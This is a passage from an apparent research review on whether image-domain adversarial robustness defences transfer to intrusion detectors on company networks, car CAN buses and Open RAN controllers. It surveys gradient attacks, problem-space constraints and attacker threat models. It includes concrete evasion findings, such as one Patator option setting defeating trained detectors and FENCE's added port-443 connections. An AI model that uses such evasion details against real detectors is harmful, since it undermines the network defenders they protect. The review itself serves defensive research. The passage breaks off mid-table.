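# Transferring adversarial robustness from image models to real-time safety-critical systems

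## Image defences and the systems they are meant to protect

Adversarial robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when somebody deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers described adversarial examples in image classifiers (models that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes) in 2013, and they have built and measured most of their defences on image classifiers ever since. Engineers have also put trained models inside systems that must respond by a deadline, such as software that detects break-ins on a company network, monitors on a car's internal wiring, mobile network controllers, and industrial plants. Attackers have reasons to fool all of these, so engineers turn to the existing defences. How well those defences work in these systems depends a good deal on what their designers assumed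 about images.

The attacks discussed here are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem with its own literature.

### The norm ball

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If an attacker can shift each number up or down by at most 8, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A person would still recognise a cat in a picture altered this way, though it would perhaps look slightly grainy. A well-chosen set of shifts, however, will make an ordinary classifier label it a dog or a truck.

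With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker may add any change δ to the image x as long as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value and ε, the perturbation budget, is 8/255. The images the attacker can produce this way form the norm ball around x. A full threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. Image researchers mostly reduce it to this inequality and the assumption that the attacker knows everything about the model. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a specified attack.

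Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm. Another common test on CIFAR-10 uses the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, with a budget of 0.5. An attacker could use the whole budget to shift one colour value by 127 steps, or spread it evenly and shift every value by a little over 2.

Attacks search the ball for the worst image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes how the model's error L changes with each input number, then moves every number by the full budget ε in the direction that increases L, giving x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back into the ball after each one. AutoAttack, now the usual test, combines four different attacks. The measured accuracy depends on which attack is used. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026)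 lists a defended ResNet-101, a mid-sized image network, that gets 71.0% of untouched ImageNet photographs right, 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. Any robust accuracy measured by attacking a model is therefore an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it.

### Four kinds of defence

In adversarial training, the algorithm searches the ball around each training image for the change that raises the error most, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on that altered image. All the extra work happens before the model goes into use, so it runs as fast as an ordinary model of the same size.

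Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and returns the majority vote. A clear enough majority yields a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer, up to a stated probability of error. If the vote is too close, the model abstains.

Purification cleans the input before it reaches the classifier, for example by adding noise and having a generative model reconstruct a plausible image. The classifier can stay unchanged, but every input must first pass through a second, often larger model.

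Detection adds a test that flags suspicious inputs, but it does not specify what the system should do next. A photo website can discard a flagged picture, whereas a controller that rejects a sensor reading still has to choose an action.

### How robust image classifiers are now

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, because more than 3,000 papers had appeared on adversarial robustness and it was often unclear which defences worked. They score every model with AutoAttack and lower the score when somebody finds a stronger attack. The leaderboard, which is in effect a record of adversarial training, admits only defences with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at run time, because defences that break these rules often just obstruct the attacker's gradient calculation and leave the model as fragile as before. The rule against randomness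 excludes randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, even though Croce and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantees are real.

The bottom of the table shows why they are so strict. ClusTR, a defence from 2020, is listed on RobustBench with 91.03% ordinary accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a more persistent attack. Both came from serious research on the easiest data in the field to experiment with, which is a reason to be cautious about any defence tested only against its inventors' own attacks.

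The table below lists the leaderboard's scores alongside the accuracy losses that Bunzel (2026) calculated for the same models in *VanillaBench* in July 2026. ImageNet, the harder of the two datasets, has 1,000 classes of photographs.

| | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended reference model, ordinary accuracy | 94.78% | 76.52% |
| Undefended reference model, robust accuracy | 0% | 0% |
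| Top leaderboard model, ordinary accuracy | 93.68% | 78.62% |
| Top leaderboard model, robust accuracy | 73.71% | 59.68% |
| Mean ordinary accuracy lost, against the same architecture | 7.59 points | 8.52 points |
| Mean ordinary accuracy lost, against the best ordinary model | 12.01 points | 17.88 points |
| The same loss for the ten most robust models | 5.85 points | 13.06 points |

Under attack, the top CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about one image in four, with only ten classes to choose from. The top ImageNet model misclassifies two in five, at half the perturbation budget. The CIFAR-10 result is still a large improvement on the best-known early adversarially trained model, from 2018, which classifies 44.04% of images correctly on the same test.

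Some papers report better figures than those on the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% robust and 95.76% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet with a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard lags the literature somewhat.

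Much of the progress came from more training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the leaderboard's top model also trained on 300 million synthetic ones. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic data directly. One of their models scored 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack after training on the original images alone, and 73.77% when nine-tenths of its training images came from a generative model. Getting the same gain on network traffic requires synthetic traffic that resembles real traffic about as faithfully as those synthetic images resemble real ones.

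Read alone, the first four rows of the table misleadingly suggest that robustness sacrifices almost no accuracy. On ImageNet, the top defended model even beats the undefended one on ordinary photographs, but the defended model is a large modern transformer and the undefended one is a ResNet-50, an old and fairly small network. Bunzel built VanillaBench to correct for this. It compares 186 defended models with ordinary models of the same architecture and with the best published ordinary model. The same-architecture gap is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. It is more reliable for ImageNet, where every comparison uses the exact architecture, than for CIFAR-10, where more than half use a close relative. The gap to the best ordinary model is larger and measures how much accuracy an organisation gives up by choosing a robust model over the best one available.

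All of these scores measure robustness to changes within a norm ball. Outside it, adversarially trained models can do worse than ordinary ones. When Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary model got 74.4% right and three adversarially trained models got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%, though they say adversarial training does help when averaged over many kinds of corruption. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs. Six volunteers named the objects with over 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while several models did much worse even with the faintest pattern. Training on such patterns helped against new shapes but not new colours. The defence failed to transfer between sets of images, which differ from each other far less than images differ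 from packets.

### Three systems with deadlines

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that flags malicious traffic. On a computer network it often works from flow records, which summarise individual connections with statistics such as duration, packets and bytes sent each way, protocol, and variation in the gaps between packets. The model receives perhaps forty to eighty of these numbers and returns "benign" or a type of attack, and the system then raises an alert or blocks the sender. A flow record is complete only once the connection has ended or a timer has cut the record off, so the detector is usually judging traffic that has already passed. Its time limit depends mostly on how fast records arrive. If a busy link produces 10,000 records a second, a single processor has on average 100 microseconds for each.

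In a vehicle the timing is tighter. The CAN bus is the shared message line that links control units such as those for the engine, brakes and steering. It has no built-in authentication, so any device on the line can send a message under another device's identifier. An IDS on the bus reads each message's identifier, arrival time and data, which is at most eight bytes in classic CAN, and flags single messages or short runs of them. At a common bus speed of 500 kilobits per second, a full message takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send, and many control messages repeat about every 10 milliseconds. If a flag comes 100 milliseconds late, ten forged commands may already have gone through. The detector also has to run on an embedded processor with a small fraction of the computing power of the graphics cards that image researchers use.

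The third system is the near-real-time controller in Open RAN, a set of specifications that lets mobile network operators combine radio equipment and software from different makers. The controller adjusts the network in loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second and runs applications called xApps. An xApp might take in signal strength, error rates and throughput from the base stations, or a picture-like plot of the radio spectrum, and return a class such as "interference" or a new setting for the radio. The deadline covers the whole loop, including receiving the measurements and sending the command, so the model has only part of that time to run.

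The spectrum plot is the most image-like of the three inputs, so image defences should be most likely to work there. A flow record resembles an image only in that the model receives both as lists of numbers.

### Carrying a defence across

The word "transfer" has two meanings in this literature. Transfer of a defence means using a defence from one domain in another, such as adversarial training on flow records. Attack transferability means that an input made to fool one model also fools a different one. Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, describe a test of attack transferability by Rigaki, who made adversarial examples against a small neural network and tested them on other intrusion detectors. A linear classifier lost 27 points of accuracy, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and has no gradient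 for an attacker to follow, lost 18 points.

Alatwi and Morisset reviewed research on adversarial attacks and defences in network intrusion detection. They searched in September 2021, found 130 papers and kept 61. Of these, 44% proposed new attacks, 28% tested existing attacks on detectors, and only 26% were mainly about defence. They concluded that nobody had designed a defence specifically for network intrusion detection. Most work on defence borrowed methods from other fields such as image recognition, chiefly adversarial training, but also removing vulnerable features and combining several models.

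That verdict is a little harsher than their own catalogue supports, since it includes some defences that look fairly specific to the task. One is a detector that reconstructs traffic from partial observations, and another is a scheme that watches for the repeated probing an attacker needs to learn a detector's behaviour. Still, they seem right that the field mostly relied on borrowed tools at the time.

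Two of their other findings affect how far the results of that period can be trusted. In 60% of the studies the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector, which Alatwi and Morisset considered unrealistic because a detector normally runs on a well-guarded machine, though they accepted that such studies help designers as stress tests. And 35% of the studies relied on one outdated family of datasets, the first of which dates from 1999. They also noted that intrusion detectors usually run in real time and so need defences with low overhead, which image classification does not require. Their selection rules excluded industrial control systems and other networks that run physical machinery, so the review has little bearing on cars or factories.

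Image defences come with at least five assumptions that are reasonable for CIFAR-10 and doubtful for the three systems above.

Designers of image defences assume that input values are continuous and can vary independently. This holds for pixels, but the values in a network flow record depend on each other, and some can only be 0 or 1. Alatwi and Morisset note that the FGSM attack can set these binary values to 0.1.

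Image defences also assume that changes are small. In images, ε stands in for "a person would not notice", but nobody inspects flow records by eye. Someone flooding a server can alter the traffic a great deal, as long as the flood still works and the label changes. In another experiment from the review, Aiken and Scott-Hayward adjusted the packet rate, payload size and two-way traffic of such a flood, and cut some classifiers' detection rate from 100% to 0%. A defence trained against small changes to each input may not have been trained on changes like these.

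Real-time systems must also respond by a deadline, but the RobustBench leaderboard lists accuracy, architecture and extra training data, not how long a model takes to answer. Wu and colleagues put one of the leading architectures at 38.8 billion operations per image, which would take nearly 0.4 seconds on a chip that performs 100 billion a second. A model that processes eighty flow statistics doesn't need to be that large, but smoothing multiplies the computation of any model it protects by the number of noisy copies. The deadline must be met even in the slowest case, whereas image papers that report speed at all tend to report an average.

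CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, but in real network traffic, benign connections far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose 1,000 connections in a million are malicious. A detector that never raises an alarm is then 99.9% accurate, while one that wrongly flags 1% of the benign connections raises about 10,000 false alarms, ten for every real attack. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy on images by seven or eight points. A similar loss could make a detector unusable if even a modest part of it took the form of false alarms.

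Finally, robust accuracy counts every mistake the same, which is harmless when a model labels a cat as a dog. In a vehicle, missing a forged brake command and blocking a genuine one are different failures, and either can hurt someone. An attacker may even prefer to cause false alarms. Alatwi and Morisset describe an attack on Kitsune, an IDS for networks of connected devices, that altered benign video traffic so that the detector would flag it as malicious. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time across this scenario and one in which malicious traffic had to evade detection. If the system responds to an alarm by disconnecting the camera, an attacker can disable the camera by triggering a false alarm.

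## Which inputs an attacker can change

Someone attacking an image classifier can usually set every colour value directly, whereas a network attacker can only influence a flow record indirectly, by running commands on a computer they control. Machines they don't control then convert the resulting traffic into numbers for the detector.

### From a command to a row of numbers

Suppose an attacker has taken over a laptop inside a company and wants to guess a server's password. Patator is a free tool for guessing passwords over SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote machine. For each guess, the laptop opens a TCP connection with a three-packet handshake. The two machines announce their software versions and agree on encryption keys, and then the laptop sends a username and password. If the guess is wrong, the server rejects it and the laptop closes the connection, after about two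 dozen packets in total.

In *What is the Problem Space?*, Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026) describe a router that copies such packets to a flow extractor. This program groups packets with the same two addresses, two port numbers and protocol, and computes a record for each connection. The detector receives only the record. In their account, the attacker controls the laptop but nothing after it, so cannot alter a packet once it has left.

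The connection might produce a record with 24 packets, 4,800 bytes and a mean packet size of 200 bytes. Many different exchanges would give the same three numbers, because the extractor keeps the statistics and discards the packets.

Preprocessing software then converts the record into a vector. It replaces the word "TCP" with three numbers, one each for the internet protocols TCP, UDP and ICMP. The TCP number is 1 and the others are 0, which is called one-hot encoding. The software also rescales each count so that the range found in the training data runs from 0 to 1. If packet counts in that data ran from 0 to 205, then 24 packets become 24/205, or 0.117.

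### One gradient step on a flow record

The table below shows the result of applying the fast gradient sign method to this record, which moves every input up or down by a budget of 0.1. The directions are invented for illustration, as are the training ranges of 0 to 100,000 for bytes and 0 to 1,000 for mean packet size. SYN is a one-bit flag that marks the opening packets of a TCP connection.

| Feature | Real record | Scaled | After the step | In original units |
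|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol is TCP | yes | 1 | 0.9 | none |
| Protocol is UDP | no | 0 | 0.1 | none |
| Protocol is ICMP | no | 0 | 0.1 | none |
| SYN flag present | yes | 1 | 0.9 | none |
| Packets | 24 | 0.117 | 0.217 | 44.5 |
| Bytes | 4,800 | 0.048 | 0.148 | 14,800 |
| Mean packet size | 200 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 100 |

No connection could produce the new record, which breaks five rules:

- A connection uses one of the three protocols, so one value must be 1 and the other two 0. Here all three are above 0, and they add up to 1.1.
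- A flag is either present or absent, so 0.9 means nothing.
- UDP and ICMP have no SYN flag, so a record that is partly UDP should not have one.
- Nobody can send half a packet.
- The mean must equal bytes divided by packets. That is 14,800/44.5, or about 333, but the record has 100.

Rounding fixes the first four, but it also undoes the attack's changes to the protocol and the flag. The mean needs recalculating, and the correct value is well above the original 200, whereas the attack was meant to lower it.

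The budget of 0.1 means little here because its size in packets or bytes depends on the range of the training data. For this record, it allows a change of about 20 packets or 10,000 bytes. If the training data had included a single 10-gigabyte backup, the same budget would have allowed an extra gigabyte.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), Espindola, Santin and colleagues measured how often gradient attacks produce contradictory records. They trained a small neural network on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of generated traffic, and attacked the 4,788 denial-of-service records that it detected. They checked the altered records against eight rules, for example that the mean packet length lies between the shortest and the longest. The many-step PGD attack, with a budget of 0.1 and only the 25 traffic-volume features to change, got 3,895 records past the model, and 3,894 of them broke at least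 one rule.

Changes to the 24 timing features broke the rules much less often, at least with the one-step attack. Of the 2,942 records it got past the model, only 58 broke a rule, compared with 1,618 of 2,872 for PGD. The low count is weak evidence that the records are realistic, because seven of the eight rules concern bytes and packet lengths, and the eighth covers timing only for connections in which one side sent nothing. The one-step attack also reversed 66 of the 219 strong correlations between features, so many of these records may be impossible in ways that nobody checked.

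Espindola and colleagues also altered packets and reran the extractor. As expected, no strong correlation reversed and no record broke a rule, because a mean computed from actual packets is always consistent with them.

### What a real change has to satisfy

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), whose experiments were on Android malware. The problem space is the set of real objects, such as apps or connections, and the feature space is the set of vectors a model can receive. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its vector, x = φ(z). For images, φ does almost nothing because the picture already consists of the numbers the model needs. For network traffic, φ includes the flow extractor and all the preprocessing.

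A gradient attack computes a change δ to the feature vector x, giving a target vector x + δ. The attacker then needs an object z′ whose features φ(z′) equal x + δ. There may be no such object, or there may be thousands, and φ cannot be inverted to find one. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. If φ is differentiable, the attacker can carry the gradient back through it to the object. The attacker generally can't do this with flow extraction, because it involves counting, sorting packets into connections and taking maxima.

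*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that this is a serious barrier for attackers and in most cases rules out the direct use of gradient attacks. That seems right about gradient attacks. But any vector that the detector classifies as benign will do, so an attacker can change the traffic, run an extractor, look at the result and try again. The attack in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) searches in roughly this way. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes that attack as changing the gaps between packets and inserting extra ones, using a generative model and particle swarm optimisation, a search method that needs no gradient.

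Pierazzi and colleagues set four constraints on any such search:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make at all. The attacker with the laptop can add packets, pad them or wait between them, but cannot leave out the handshake, because without it there is no connection.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does its job. The password guesses must still reach the server. Since no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, Pierazzi and colleagues treat two objects as equivalent if they pass the same set of tests.
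- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever ordinary software handles the object before the model does. If a firewall drops malformed packets, an attack that depends on malformed packets fails before the detector receives anything.
- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it, which probably matters less for traffic than for images.

Even a change that meets all four constraints will rarely produce the exact vector the attacker wanted. Suppose the attacker wants a higher packet count and sends 20 extra packets. The byte count also rises, the connection may last longer, the mean packet size changes, and the server's acknowledgements add traffic in the other direction. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features. The attacker aims for x + δ and gets x + δ + η, where η contains the side effects. The side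 effects may push the record back towards "malicious" or further into "benign". They may also be much larger than δ, so a defender can't assume that a real attack stays inside a norm ball.

### Which features the attacker controls

An attacker can directly set the exact value of some features, such as the size of a packet they send. They can change the mean and variance of packet sizes only indirectly, by changing the packets and accepting any effect on other statistics. The number of bytes the server sends back is even harder to control because it depends on the server's software. Other features are entirely outside the attacker's control.

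elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, turn this into a score for how easily an attacker could manipulate each flow feature in real traffic. A defender could use such a score to choose which features to drop, or which ones randomized smoothing should cover.

Researchers disagree most about timing. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) gives round-trip time, the time between sending a packet and receiving its reply, as an example of a feature the attacker can't control. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) lets the attacker change a connection's duration. Chernikova and Oprea argue that an attacker can keep a connection open by sending a packet now and then, because Zeek, a widely used program for logging connections, treats a connection as closed after a period of silence.

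Both can be right, because the answer depends on the feature and on who owns the machine at the other end. An attacker can always lengthen the gaps between outgoing packets by waiting, but cannot make the network faster or decide when somebody else's server replies. Chernikova and Oprea, however, study an infected computer that contacts a machine belonging to the attacker, who could delay the replies too and so partly control even the round-trip time. Waiting also makes a flood or a long series of password guesses less effective.

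Control over timing may also help an attacker less than expected. Verkerken and colleagues simulated Patator under 24 combinations of network conditions, using three different delays, with and without lost, corrupted and duplicated packets. They tested ten detectors by training five types of model on each of two datasets. One detector missed the attack completely, but the others still detected between 73% and 99% of the malicious flows, down from almost 100%. On a real computer, the attacker would also have needed administrator rights to degrade the connection in this way. However, these were blanket changes that nobody had tuned against the detectors.

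### Whether the constraints protect the detector

Sheatsley and colleagues tested how much an attacker can still do when they must obey many rules and can set few features. They compared two intrusion datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, with two image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of German road signs. Their attack adapts an older method, JSMA, which changes only the few features with the most influence on the model's output. After each change, the algorithm checks whether the record is still legal for its protocol. If the attack switches the service from TFTP, which runs over UDP, to FTP, which runs over TCP, the algorithm also changes the protocol to TCP and sets every feature that doesn't apply to TCP to zero.

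The constraints barely hindered the attack, which succeeded more than 95% of the time on network data, about as often as on images. It made one NSL-KDD model classify at least 99% of the records in every attack class as benign by changing about four features in each record. Sheatsley and colleagues also built universal perturbations, which are single precomputed changes that work on many records. Sometimes changing three features was enough to fool the model on more than 80% of the test records.

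However, a record can follow the rules and still be useless to the attacker. The algorithm often changed the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because IRC records in the training data were mostly benign, but someone trying to break into a mail server can't do it over IRC. The rules were also loose, because the algorithm learned them from the data and allowed a feature with a protocol if the two had appeared together in at least one training record. They therefore didn't require a mean to be consistent with the corresponding total.

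Sheatsley and colleagues accept that checking whether an altered record is still an attack is hard, especially for a dataset as old as NSL-KDD. They barred the attack from changing randomly chosen features, reasoning that an attacker can leave alone whichever features carry the attack's meaning and change others. The attack's success rate began to fall when it could still change only about 12 of the 41 features. With five, it was still slightly under 50%. This is a good answer to the worry about meaning, but the features a real attacker could change would probably be closely related, like packets and bytes, and so harder to change independently than five random ones.

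FENCE deals with both weaknesses. Chernikova and Oprea used CTU-13, a dataset of Czech university traffic that includes machines infected with Neris, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Their algorithm finds the feature with the largest gradient and updates every feature that depends on it. If it raises the number of packets, it adjusts the bytes to fit the maximum packet size, keeps the duration within a realistic range, and recalculates the minimum and maximum. If the result is too far from the original, it halves the step. The attacker can only add traffic, so the infected machine's existing activity continues unchanged.

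FENCE attacked two detectors. One received individual connections, and the attacker could change only the packets sent, the bytes sent and the duration. The attack succeeded every time within an ℓ2 distance of 2, but that detector was already poor, and a baseline that changed random features by random amounts fooled it 73% of the time. The other detector was much better. It received 756 statistics about each computer's traffic, and the attacker could influence 432 of them. The random baselines did badly against it, but FENCE still succeeded 99% of the time at a distance of 16.

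One successful example added 12 connections to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Each had 87 packets of 1,292 bytes and lasted just over seven minutes. The total was about 1.3 megabytes, less than many web pages. Chernikova and Oprea wrote the extra log entries without sending the traffic, but sending it poses no obvious difficulty.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025). They ran seven standard attacks against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, then filtered out every altered record that broke the rules for protocols, services and flags. For the worst attack, 80.3% of the examples were invalid. The filter also made the attacks far less effective against other models. On the paper's severity score, PGD fell from 53.80 to 1.70 against a support vector machine and from 54.38 to 0.16 against a convolutional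 network.

The true share of impossible records could be higher or lower than 80.3%. Grini and colleagues write that they round values such as 0.9 to the nearest whole number, which would give 1, but their printed filter converts them to integers, which in most programming languages gives 0. A record whose TCP value had fallen to 0.9 would then have no protocol, and the filter would reject it. The filter also accepts only TCP records and has no check linking packets to bytes, although the paper discusses numerical dependencies.

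This result is compatible with the earlier ones because the attacks were generated differently. Grini and colleagues used attacks designed for images, which could break the rules, and then counted the altered records that still obeyed them. Sheatsley and colleagues and Chernikova and Oprea enforced the rules during the search, so the attack could look for valid changes that produced the same wrong answer. Grini's results offer some evidence for this explanation. JSMA, the method that Sheatsley and colleagues adapted, alters few features and held up best. Its severity against the support vector machine fell only from 36.32 to 25.55, and against a nearest-neighbour classifier it rose from 35.39 to 44.13. Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025), in *CPAD*, also keep each altered record within the constraints during the search, and report evading a deep model on password-guessing, denial-of-service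 and bot traffic.

Pierazzi and colleagues went further and built working malware. Using about 170,000 Android apps, they produced altered malware that met all four constraints and evaded both a leading malware classifier and a version hardened against attack, usually within minutes per app. They tested apps rather than connections, but their result makes it hard to argue that constraints alone make a system safe.

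The usual way of counting successful attacks can also be misleading. Researchers normally keep the original label, so an altered flood record that the model calls benign counts as an error. Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, applied two popular attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic and suggest that the misclassifications may come from distorting the traffic class. If an attack reduces the packet rate in a flood record to that of ordinary browsing, the record no longer describes a flood, and "benign" is arguably the correct answer. They urge "extreme caution" in drawing lessons about robustness and defence from such experiments. According to Espindola and colleagues' summary, *Similarity Is Not Enough* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2026) adds that a feature-space misclassification can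 occur alongside contradictions among the traffic features.

This also matters for defence, because a defender who trains a model on distorted records labelled "malicious" may teach it to raise alarms on traffic that is harmless or impossible.

### Where the problem space begins

Verkerken and colleagues argue that altering captured packets, like altering flow records, is usually unrealistic because the change comes too late. Researchers typically add bytes to some packets in a capture file and run the extractor again. But the router recorded the original traffic, so the edited file doesn't show how the network would have handled larger packets. They would have used more bandwidth, and some might have arrived late or needed resending. In most scenarios, the attacker controls neither the router nor the file, and could much more easily run a different command.

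Verkerken and colleagues define a host-space perturbation as a different set of actions that achieves the attacker's same goal on the same computers with the same privileges. They collected 316 papers and kept the 201 that appeared to test adversarial attacks on intrusion detectors. They found none that tested attacks made by changing the attacker's commands, with one possible exception that used a Linux utility to add network delays. Only 12 of the 201 had collected their own traffic from a real network.

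Their main experiment changes one character, the value of Patator's "persistent" option. At 1, the tool keeps guessing over the same connection until the server closes it, by default after six failures; at 0, it opens a new connection for every guess. Verkerken and colleagues trained five types of model on attacks with one setting and tested them on attacks with the other. They used two standard datasets, CICIDS17 and CICIDS18, with simulated traffic for the missing setting, and then a real home network with more than 35 active devices. Each model detected at least 99.7% of attack traffic with the setting it was trained on. The table shows the share of malicious flows each model detected after the setting changed.

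| Model | CICIDS17, trained on all its attacks | CICIDS18, trained on setting 1 | Home network, trained on setting 1 | Home network, trained on setting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 7.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | under 0.1% | 0% | 49% | 100% |
| Neural network | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

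Training on more varied data did not reliably improve detection. A gradient boosting model trained only on Patator and benign traffic from CICIDS17 detected 98.6% of the changed flows. The same type of model trained on every attack in the dataset detected almost none.

The two settings produce very different records. On the home network, flow duration and several timing features differed more than fourfold, while the number of acknowledgement flags only about doubled. Verkerken and colleagues knew how the tool worked, but say they could not have predicted which features would change or by how much. To show the danger of guessing, they took real flows from one setting and imitated the other by multiplying or dividing packets and bytes by six, then corrected all the dependent features so that every record was valid. The five models trained on real flows from the imitated setting should have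 caught all of these records, but three caught none. A record can therefore satisfy every arithmetic rule and still be a poor imitation of real traffic, which is a problem for any study that relies on validity checks alone.

Some people would not call this an adversarial attack, because nobody computes a gradient, the features change hugely, and the models fail because the traffic is unlike anything in their training data. Verkerken and colleagues answer that the change is tiny where the attacker makes it, and that a real attacker doesn't care how much the record's features change as a result. The label hardly matters to a defender, because adversarial training inside a small norm ball would not cover a fourfold change in duration either way.

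A defender could probably catch Patator by adding both settings to the training data, but attackers can use other tools. Verkerken and colleagues took the models whose training data included only Patator's persistent setting and tested them against two more password guessers, Hydra and Medusa. Almost all of Hydra's flows evaded three of the five model types on both datasets, though the support vector machine and the neural network caught over 89%. Eight of the ten detectors caught less than 34% of Medusa's flows. The evidence is mostly about password guessing, and an attacker who can't test a command against the detector first can't know whether it will get through, but trying another free tool takes little effort.

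Verkerken and colleagues leave out vehicles and industrial plants, where the path from the attacker to the model is different. An attacker with access to a car's CAN bus directly chooses the identifier, data and sending time of their own messages. Many detectors measure the interval between messages with the same identifier. Forged messages shorten this interval because the genuine control unit keeps sending every 10 milliseconds or so. To lengthen it, the attacker would have to silence or delay the genuine unit.

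In a mobile network, the attacker chooses what their own transmitter sends. By the time that signal reaches the base station, distance and walls have weakened and distorted it, and it has mixed with the signals of everyone else nearby. The attacker therefore can't set individual pixels in the resulting spectrum plot, even though it may look like a photograph. They can add energy at chosen times and frequencies, but would find it very hard to remove anyone else's. A norm ball around the plot treats adding and removing energy as equally easy.

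## What attackers know, can reach and have time to do

Image researchers usually assume that the attacker has a complete copy of the model and as much time as they need. Someone attacking a detector on a company network or in a car may have neither. The attacks a defender should test against depend on how much access and time the attacker has, and researchers disagree sharply about how much that is.

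### Five parts of a threat model

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe an attacker who already controls at least one computer inside the network, such as the hijacked laptop in the password-guessing example, and wants to go unnoticed. They divide this attacker's position into five parts:

- Training data: whether the attacker can read the data the detector learned from, write to it, or neither.
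- Feature set: whether they know all, some or none of the statistics the detector receives.
- Detection model: whether they know the trained model itself, fully or in part.
- Oracle: whether they can send traffic and find out how the detector classified it, and how often.
- Manipulation depth: whether they can change only their own traffic, or the feature values computed from it.

Most of these are hard to get. A company that builds its own detector keeps the training data on a well-protected machine, and a company that buys one never receives the data. Only a few devices can contact the machine that runs the model, and access requires administrator rights. An attacker with that access could disable the detector and wouldn't need adversarial examples. Changing feature values directly would require control of the software that computes them, which is nearly the same level of access.

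Attackers can guess some of the features a detector uses, because detectors that read flow records tend to use similar statistics. Duration, packet count and byte count are very likely to be included. Learning the full list is much harder. Even stolen training data might not reveal it, since some companies store raw packets and compute the features only when the detector runs.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the most realistic attacker changes their own traffic, knows some of the features, has no training data and gets no feedback. Published attacks often assumed a much stronger attacker. In their survey of work up to March 2021, every paper that used the detector as an oracle gave the attacker complete feedback, and several set no limit on the number of queries.

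### Why the attacker rarely learns the verdict

An image classifier behind a web page returns its answer to whoever uploaded the picture, but an intrusion detector sends its alert to a security administrator's console. An attacker guessing passwords from a laptop sees only that the server rejected another one, which happens whether or not the detector raised an alarm. If somebody disconnects the laptop three hours later, the attacker can't tell which connection gave them away, or whether the machine learning model was involved. If nothing happens, the detector may have been fooled, or the alert may be waiting in a queue.

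Apruzzese and colleagues describe three exceptions. The detector may be linked to a system that blocks malicious traffic automatically, so an attacker who knows that the link exists and covers their kind of traffic can check which connections get through. The attacker might break into the detector's logs, which is unlikely. Or they might buy the same commercial product and test it in private, without limit, though their copy may be configured differently from the target's.

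Querying the system is also risky. Each query adds suspicious traffic, and a burst of them may trigger simpler alarms that count unusual events. A careful attacker would spread the queries over days or weeks, which leaves more time for someone to notice.

### Three attackers compared

The table below applies the five parts to the three systems and adds a row for time. Apruzzese and colleagues studied only network detectors, so the second and third columns are an extension of their scheme, inferred from how a CAN bus and an Open RAN controller work.

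| | Hijacked laptop on a company network | Hijacked control unit on a CAN bus | Malicious xApp on a shared controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None | Similar data, from another car of the same model | Similar data, if it can read the same measurements |
| Features | Some, by guesswork | All the raw messages, but not how the detector processes them | Probably most, because the interfaces are standardised |
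| Model | None | None, unless they extract it from a car they own | None |
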